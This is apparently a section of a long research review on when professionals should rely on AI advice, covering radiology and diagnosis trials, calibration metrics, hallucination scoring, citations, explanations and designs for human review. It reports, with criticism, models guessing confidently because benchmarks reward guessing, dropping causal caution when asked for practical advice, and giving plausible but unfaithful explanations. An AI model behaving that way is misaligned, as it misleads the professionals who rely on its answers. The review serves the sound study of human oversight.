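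Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If their explanation is right, this arrangement suits tasks that the person does better than the AI, but wastes part of the AI's advantage on tasks that the AI does better.

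Most of those systems predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar, with people using AI doing better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results cover the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause.

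Such averages somewhat overstate the case for deference. The comparison with "the better of the two" uses whichever score came out higher, which is partly luck in a small experiment. It also leaves out tasks that the AI could not attempt alone, because it needs a score for the AI working by itself, so people get no credit for what they contribute to those tasks. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. They also did better than they had unaided, even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve, so they benefited from the AI in ways other than following its answers.

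### Information the AI lacks

The rule of following the more accurate source fails when the less accurate one has evidence that the other lacks. A cloudy area on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and without one the radiologist should think more seriously about cancer. An AI system that is given only the image cannot take the cough into account, however accurate it is on average.

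*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of such information. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays. Yu and colleagues used data from the same experiment in their study of radiologists. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI system, both or neither. The AI system, CheXpert, was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it used only the image. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

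The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. A statistical model that optimally combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' estimates did better than the AI alone. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, which would have been lost if they had always followed the AI.

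They did not ignore the AI. Their estimates ended up 18% closer to its predictions when they could see them. Agarwal and colleagues explain the lack of improvement by two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. They describe each radiologist's final estimate with an equation:

log(final odds) = *a* × log(strength of AI evidence) + *b* × log(odds from own evidence)

The strength of the AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if she did not. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have *a* = *b* = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *a* and 0.88 for *b*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

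Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is eight times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she should multiply her odds by eight, which gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would reach only 34%.

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still moves her estimate in the right direction, so underweighting alone cannot make her worse than she would be without it. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a cloudy patch and puts the chance at 70%, and the AI puts it at 40%. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she raises her estimate because 40% is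 far above 10%. But the AI analysed the same patch and gave a lower figure, so she should probably lower hers. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the prediction as independent pointed in the wrong direction. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt them when it was uncertain.

Because of these mistakes, having either the AI or a radiologist decide a case alone was usually better than having a radiologist read it with the AI's help. Who should decide depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis, which corresponds to *L*. Agarwal and colleagues assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. If missing a cloudy area in the lung costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is expensive enough, radiologists should read 51% of cases, mainly those where the AI is uncertain,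 and should read most of these without seeing its prediction.

Defenders of deference can reply that the AI should be given the missing information, since a language model can read a clinical history, which CheXpert could not. But someone has to know which facts matter and enter them. People easily leave facts out, like the patient in Fialkow's example who does not mention how long a symptom has lasted. Doctors also notice things that are never recorded, such as a patient's hesitation before answering. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as a case for diagnosis without doctors, partly because clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts in every case given to GPT-4.

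### Errors that people and AI share

When people and AI tend to make the same mistakes, a human check is less useful and agreement between them is weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong on 10 of every 100 questions and the professional on 20. If their errors are independent, the professional knows the right answer to 8 of the 10 questions the AI gets wrong, and when the two agree, they are right 97% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 8 of every 100 questions, perhaps because both learned from the same outdated textbook, the professional can correct at most 2 of the AI's 10 errors, and when the two agree, they are right only 91% of the time.

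When the AI and the professional share errors, the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements instead of 69%, which strengthens the case for following it when they disagree. But shared errors also leave more mistakes in the answers they agree on, and neither deferring to the AI nor a second look by the same professional will catch those. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions on shared errors under which a person and an AI together must beat either alone. Current models did not meet these conditions on several sets of real forecasting questions, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's helped little.

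A user can also pass an error on to the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested it did not. In a simulation for *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a model diagnosed each case alone, after reading an expert's opinion, and after reading a poor one. The clinician's input moved the model's recommendations in both good and bad directions. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore describe the patient without giving her own diagnosis.

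### Severity, skill and the duty to give reasons

A source that makes fewer errors may still do more harm. Suppose an AI tool is wrong in 4% of cases, at an average cost of $50,000 per error, and a professional is wrong in 8%, at an average cost of $10,000. The tool's errors cost an average of $2,000 per case, and the professional's cost $800. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the radiologists' decisions that the radiologists treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition, so a simple count of errors would not have matched the radiologists' priorities.

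A defender can repair the argument by replacing "makes fewer errors" with "causes a smaller expected loss". This principle is better but harder to apply, because most tests of AI systems count errors without rating their severity.

Relying on AI may also erode doctors' skills, as one study of colonoscopy suggests. They would then be less able to detect errors, and the AI's advantage over them would grow even if the AI did not improve. If doctors rely on AI because it is more accurate today, that reliance can therefore make later comparisons more favourable to the AI. Letting a skill lapse is reasonable when a tool can replace it reliably, will always be available, and fails in ways that are easy to notice, but almost-right errors are hard to notice.

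Some professionals also owe other people reasons for their decisions. An advisory committee of the New York courts, whose guidance Williams examines, allows judges to delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. The losing party is entitled to know which law and facts decided the case, and she learns neither from being told that the tool is right 95% of the time. A doctor who recommends surgery has to explain why this patient needs it. An AI system can write out reasons, and a professional may adopt them if she has examined them and agrees, but then she is exercising her own judgment instead of simply deferring.

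The strongest argument for deferring to AI is that professionals already depend on fallible colleagues. A surgeon acts on a pathologist's report without looking at the slide, and a partner relies on an associate's research. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, adds that people misstate judgments and grow careless when tired, and that many litigators do not read the cases they cite. It gives no figures for the claim about litigators, and a reader who has practised for more than thirty years replies that he has never seen this happen.

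The comparison with colleagues shows that professionals can rely on advice that isn't perfect, without checking every result themselves. But a surgeon can phone the pathologist to ask how sure she is, and she answers for her report. The hospital also has years of experience with pathologists' mistakes. Similar reliance on an AI tool is justified where tests have revealed its typical errors and someone has accepted responsibility for them. Its accuracy may then be a good enough reason to act. Sánchez describes an AI system that tested 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results. It found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. The system answered a narrow question, and the researchers had measured both kinds of error.

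### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Lawyers have less freedom to rely on AI than the cost formula suggests, because they must stand behind everything they file. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this duty often makes the net value of AI to lawyers negligible. AI models have no way to determine whether a statement is true, and users cannot see how the models reach their answers. Lawyers must therefore verify the output thoroughly, and any gain in efficiency brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify".

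In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis, not a measured result. He adds that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers trust AI more, which makes verification more important. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) notes, however, that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and much more for core legal work.

Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what the check has to cover. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to research and write a memo. With AI, she spends half an hour producing a draft and five hours checking its thirty claims, at ten minutes each, so she saves four and a half hours. But the draft may leave out a decision that binds the court. Williams points out that nothing in a document shows what is missing from it, so the lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work. If a fresh search takes six hours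 and does not overlap with the checking, the total is eleven and a half hours, an hour and a half more than she would need without AI.

A critique in Slaw objects that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from a blank page. It also criticises Yuvaraj for offering no studies of how long lawyers spend on each task, though it gives no times of its own. A reader's comment on the critique replies that looking up a real case takes a known amount of time, but a lawyer can search indefinitely for an invented one. The reader adds that checking for what an AI system has omitted is as much of a burden as checking what it has included.

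Both sides can be right because they start from different ways of working. A partner who would have checked a junior lawyer's memo anyway does no extra work by checking an AI draft instead, unless the draft needs a closer check. A lawyer who would have done the research herself would have read the cases as part of writing the memo. If she uses AI, she still has to read them to check the draft, so she saves only the time she would have spent on searching and writing.

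The medical trials offer some support for Yuvaraj's argument outside law. Doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues spent a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 seconds without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions. But none of these doctors had to write a long document, and AI probably saves the most time in work that is mostly writing.

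Checking an answer can also take much less work than producing it. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes the same approach for law, in which an AI model suggests an argument and a program accepts or rejects it. The model can then be unreliable, because the user never sees an argument that fails the check. Someone must first translate the relevant law into a language the program can process, which is easier for a tax threshold than for a standard such as "reasonable care". A program could confirm that a deadline falls six years after the date a lawyer entered, but it could not detect that the lawyer had entered the date of signing instead of the date of the breach.

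## Confidence, citations and explanations as guides

A reviewer who has time to check only part of an AI answer needs to know which part is most likely to be wrong. The system can state how confident it is, cite its sources or explain its reasoning. These signals help only if they differ between right and wrong claims, or if they make a wrong claim easier to find.

### Calibration and discrimination

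*Model calibration* is the match between the confidence a model states and how often it turns out to be right. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence, about 180 of them are right. Researchers usually measure this with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

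ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence − share right|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number. Suppose a legal research tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 679 | 97% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 5 | 1.0 |
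| 70% | 100 | 51 | 51% | 19 | 1.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | | 4.3 |

The tool is overconfident in every group, and its ECE is 4.3 points. A rival tool that is also right 900 times but always states 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help users find the 100 wrong answers.

*Discrimination* is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The tool in the table has an AUC of 0.81, while the rival's is 0.5, no better than chance. A lawyer with time to check 300 of the first tool's answers could choose those with a stated confidence of 90% or less, which contain 79 of its 100 errors. Any 300 of the rival's answers would contain about 30 errors.

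Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. A firm that has kept a record like the one in the table can read "99%" as 97% and "70%" as 51%. This correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve discrimination.

A low calibration error doesn't mean a model is accurate either. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could be wrong every time and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence in each answer.

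### What readers think a model knows

When a language model has to answer A, B, C or D, it calculates a probability for each letter. Readers rarely see these probabilities and have to judge the answer from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in them. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions, and 301 people estimated the chance that each answer was right.

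The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

The study's design partly explains that overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone used to a better chatbot would have expected higher accuracy. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because the AUC doesn't directly depend on how common errors are.

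In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to be meaningful. All three models are far behind those of late 2026, but the effect of length comes from the reader, so a better model won't necessarily remove it.

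Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's probability, with "I am not sure" when it was low and "I am sure" when it was high. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones more reliably. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most readers knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A lawyer or doctor should gain more, because she can look up a claim when she learns that it is doubtful. In the trial of ChatGPT-5.1's advice, accuracy ratings raised doctors' scores, which supports this.

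### How people respond to expressed doubt

The confidence an answer expresses strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used a simulated trivia task, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They also relied on 68% of answers that began with the neutral "I would answer it's", so they treated an answer with no stated confidence as a fairly confident one.

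*When Should I Trust This* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues had a language model open some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". The phrases affected both trust and reliance, but the effect depended heavily on the exact wording, which makes verbal confidence hard to design.

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, even though it looks precise. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. For a memo with thirty claims, "90%" could therefore mean a one in ten chance of any error, or three false claims. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

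Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with confidence labels, percentages or source labels, and others had none. The labels had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Professionals often never learn whether an answer was right, so first impressions matter more to them. The experiment did not measure whether people would have acted on the answers.

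The doubt a model expresses can also depend on what the user asks for. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 six scenarios about companies' use of generative AI. In each, the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When prompted for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgement in 92% to 100% of their responses. When prompted for practical advice on the same data, they withheld it in only 7% to 18%. These models are newer than those in most experiments on reliance, so the problem is not confined to older systems.

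A one-sentence request to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently identify the problem but left it out of their advice. But caution was the right response in all six scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the same request would also produce caution about sound causal claims. An analyst who wants a recommendation can still ask separately what the evidence fails to establish, and treat the reply as a list of things to check.

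### Why models guess instead of declining

Kalai and colleagues argue that models also express too little doubt because of how developers test them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it, and developers who choose between models by their scores end up favouring the ones that guess. Only one of the ten influential tests that the researchers examined gave any credit for "I don't know".

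In a comparison of two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers, ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Declining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The table applies this to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

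| Required confidence (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | Decline |

The right penalty depends on the work. If acting on a right answer saves a lawyer $300 and acting on a wrong one costs her client $2,700, the penalty should be nine, and an unchecked answer is worth acting on only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of retrieval systems, sets the penalty at four, which implies an 80% threshold.

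Kalai and colleagues report that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The Spec does not set a threshold for how confident a model should be before it answers. Whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, which the ranking does not specify.

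Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers helps, but not enough. When Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, the models generally declined more often if the prompt set a higher confidence threshold. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. A professional can put such a threshold in her own prompt, but she shouldn't assume that every answer she gets meets it.

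The researchers also had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. With no penalty in the prompt, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when they subtracted a point for each wrong answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the model more reliable. The experiment shows which methods each scoring rule favours, but not how much less models would hallucinate if developers changed the rules.

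More recent models do much better on tests of this kind. AA-Omniscience, which covers subjects including law, health and business, gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

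The model gets 79% of the questions right, so a score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Someone who sees a full answer can therefore expect it to be right about 87% of the time (79 out of 91) on questions this hard. That is accurate enough to score above zero with a penalty of one or three points for each wrong answer. With a penalty of nine, the same answers would score about −29, although the model might decline more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

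Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. The share of a model's answers that are wrong therefore depends on both this rate and how many questions it gets right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. If a model with that rate gets 50% of questions right, it answers 2% of all questions wrongly, and about 4% of the answers it gives are wrong. If it gets only 10% right, more than a quarter of its answers are wrong. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, since the third-lowest belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

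### What citations let a reader check

Unlike a confidence figure, a citation lets the reader compare a claim with its source. It also makes the comparison faster. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $5 a minute, a claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and checking it would catch 90% of errors. If she needs ten minutes to find the relevant passage, checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $2,800. If a link takes her straight to the passage and she needs only one minute, that threshold falls to about $280.

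She gets this benefit only if she opens the source. Research that Warren and colleagues review suggests that people often don't follow links to outside pages but engage more with evidence on the same screen, for example under a dropdown. In another experiment they cite, sources made people more confident in their answers. People who verified the sources got better at judging when they could rely on the AI, though some over-reliance remained.

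A citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, whether the reader never opens it or opens it and misjudges it. Doctors in Chanda's dermatology study gave up right answers because a passage seemed to support a wrong one. The most useful citation therefore points to the sentence that should contain the claim and shows enough surrounding text to reveal an exception or a different set of facts. Even then, the reader can't use it to check what the answer omits.

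### When explanations help

An explanation can persuade a reader without helping her judge whether the answer is right. In the law school test experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations helped people only when the AI was right.

The way models produce explanations may be part of the reason that a model can assign an answer a low probability and then generate text that firmly supports it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. They also suggest that people prefer detailed explanations when they rate a model's output, so training on those ratings makes its explanations more convincing. Either idea would explain the mismatch, but both are conjectures.

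The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes between an explanation's *plausibility* (whether it makes sense to people), *faithfulness* (whether it reflects how the model reached the answer) and *utility* (whether it helps someone do the task). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can create unjustified confidence and hide the reason for a failure.

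For a professional checking a single answer, utility matters most. In a study where people solved mazes with a simulated AI, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. In the earlier morphine example, the AI might add that its 20 mg dose "follows standard paediatric guidance", which gives the doctor nothing to check. If it instead shows its working as "0.1 mg/kg × 20 kg = 20 mg", she can see within seconds that the result should be 2 mg. The working helps her even if the model did not reach its answer that way, because she only needs to check the arithmetic.

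Written reasoning is harder to check than arithmetic. A lawyer testing a legal argument has to confirm each premise, and a long explanation may add premises without making any easier to verify. A short list of the facts and dates the answer assumes would often help her more, because she can compare it with the client's file. In the contract claim example, where the AI counted six years from the date of signing, the list would show the wrong starting date.

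### Disclaimers, marked claims and partial answers

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. The warning may make people more careful overall, but it is the same for every answer, so it can't help them decide which ones to check. A tool that always states 90% confidence has the same weakness. A reader who discounts every answer equally will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

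An AI tool can direct a reviewer's attention by marking individual claims as doubtful. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 14 of the wrong ones. By checking only the marked claims, a careful reviewer could find 70% of the errors with a tenth of the work. The error rate among the unmarked claims would be about 0.7%, compared with 2% overall.

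But 86 of the 100 marked claims are right, so she should check a marked claim rather than delete it. People may reject marked claims anyway. One study that Warren and colleagues cite found that highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In another, highlighting according to factuality made answers easier to validate and increased trust. Marking some claims also encourages readers to skip the rest, which is reasonable for a textbook reference but not for a drug dose.

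A tool can go further and decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining is often the best response to a one-line factual question, but for a long document it may discard much sound work. Suppose a memo contains 27 claims that are each 99.7% likely to be right and three that are each 83% likely. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole memo is right is about 53%, so a tool with a 90% threshold would have to refuse to write it. The chance that the 27 stronger claims are all right is 92%. A tool that gave only those claims and listed the three points it could not settle would meet the threshold and save the lawyer most of the work.

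*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of their later article, similarly proposes that a model should give the most useful response in which it has at least the required confidence. Asked for a birthday, it might say "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. In professional work, the partial answer also has to state what it leaves out. If the tool silently dropped the three weak claims, the memo would look complete, and the lawyer would have no reason to look for them.

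## Ways of organising human review

Human review catches errors only if the reviewer has enough time to examine the answer, enough knowledge to recognise mistakes, evidence that did not come from the AI system, and the authority to overrule it. A doctor with an hour to send 200 AI-drafted messages lacks time. An analyst who has an AI memo but not the company's filing lacks independent evidence. A loan officer who must write a two-page justification whenever she departs from the AI's recommendation is formally allowed to overrule it but will rarely do so.

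A signature shows who is responsible for an answer, but not whether these conditions held. The lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* could have changed anything in it, but left the checking to others. Laws on human review also tend to focus on the reviewer's authority. ECGI, a corporate governance institute, notes that Washington State's law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review", which essentially means review by someone with the authority to alter the decision. A reviewer with that authority could meet this requirement even with only ten seconds per case.

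### Making the reviewer think first

In one design, the reviewer judges the case before she sees the AI's answer, so that she has her own opinion to compare with it. Other designs delay the answer or show it only when she requests it. Researchers call these designs *cognitive forcing functions*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

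*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs online with 199 laypeople. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In some conditions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, they either answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

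| | No AI | AI answer shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, the designs made no significant difference. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those meals should have raised the overall figure by almost five points. It rose by only one point, which suggests that participants also made less use of good advice. A forcing design is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

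Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so judging first may work no better than a short delay. Everett and colleagues also found little difference in their trial between doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion and those who answered after.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and busy reviewers may look for ways around them. The designs also helped participants who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped the others. When the advice was wrong, the share of fully correct answers, which had to include the best replacement ingredient, rose from 2% to 11% in that group. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

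Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's advice suits a diagnosis better than a long document, because a lawyer who had already written her own memo would have little use for the AI's. Before opening the AI's draft, she can instead list the issues and deadlines she expects it to cover. The list takes a few minutes to write, and she can then check the draft against it for omissions.

An AI tool can also flag a decision that needs careful thought without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues gave about 300 chess players AI help at critical moments. In some games the AI revealed the best move, and in others it only flagged the moment as important. Players did better with either kind of help than without AI. Those who were shown the best move did better at that moment but made more mistakes in the moves that followed. Flags helped less at first but led to better play afterwards,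 and they gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move. The chess advice was highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether flags help people catch errors. It suggests that a tool could mark a risky contract clause for an experienced lawyer and leave the judgement to her.

### Choosing which claims to check

To check an answer claim by claim, the reviewer splits it into separate statements, opens the source for each, and notes the passage that shows whether the statement is correct. Her notes are better evidence that she checked the answer than her edits to the draft.

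The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues comes close to testing this method. Doctors in the study often accepted a passage that was merely on the right topic, so a reviewer should ask whether the claim could be false even if everything in the passage is true.

Checking every claim often takes too long. Suppose a report has 40 claims, two of which are wrong, and a reviewer checks ten at random, recognising any error she checks. Her chance of missing both errors is (30/40) × (29/39), or about 56%, where the first fraction is the chance of missing one error and the second is the chance of then missing the other. She has a 6% chance of finding both. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to check 31 claims.

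Now suppose ten of the claims are high-stakes, such as deadlines or doses, and an error in any of them would cost $50,000. An error in any of the other 30 would cost $500, and every claim is equally likely to be wrong.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding an error | Errors left, on average | Loss left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.0 | $25,750 |
| Ten at random | 44% | 1.5 | $19,313 |
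| 31 at random | 95% | 0.45 | $5,794 |
| The ten with the highest stakes | 44% | 1.5 | $750 |

Checking the high-stakes claims removes 97% of the expected loss, compared with 25% for checking ten at random, even though it finds no more errors. It also does better than checking three times as many claims at random.

However, the high-stakes claims may not be typical, so they are a poor guide to the error rate in the other 30. The reviewer can also check a few of those 30 at random and, if she finds an error, check the rest, because errors often cluster. Neither check reveals omissions, because both cover only the 40 claims.

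A firm can scale review across documents in the same way, checking a court filing in full and reading an internal summary quickly. It can use the cost formula in the section on justified reliance to decide which documents need a full check.

### A second reader

A second reader helps most if she works without seeing the first reader's conclusions. If each reader catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. The second reader costs as much as the first but adds only 24 percentage points.

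A second reader adds less if some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose two readers work independently, each catching 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, and half the errors are easy and half are hard. Each reader catches 60% overall. Together they catch 75%, compared with 84% if all errors were equally hard to catch.

Breast screening provides the largest test. In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than the usual two readers, so adding a second person isn't always the best option. If both readers see the AI's marks before they judge, one wrong mark can mislead them both.

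When two readers disagree, someone has to find out who is right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared AI models with hospital staff at extracting quality measures from records. Nearly half of the disagreements came from human error. If the hospital had treated its staff as correct, it would have replaced many right answers with wrong ones.

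### Planting errors

A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in a share of the answers. Reviewers check the answers as usual, and software then removes any planted errors that remain before the answers go out.

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 60%. If she also found six real errors in the same period, there were probably about ten, and she missed about four. But because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, so she could plausibly have missed anywhere from one to eleven real errors. If she caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 70%.

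Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The evidence for this is indirect. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in clinical practice, but half the laboratory cases contained cancer. A few planted errors a week would not make errors nearly that common.

The measured rate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the errors the AI actually makes. An invented case is easy to catch, and a reviewer who finds every one may still overlook a real case that the AI has misdescribed.

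### AI models as critics

A second AI model can examine an answer before a person does. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (NCT07328815) used three models this way. The participating doctors assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

One group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured rating of each recommendation, based on the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the registered protocol, red meant that this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was higher but below 100%, and green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

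Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which flawed recommendations lowered doctors' scores in Qazi's trial, though the two trials used different models and are not directly comparable.

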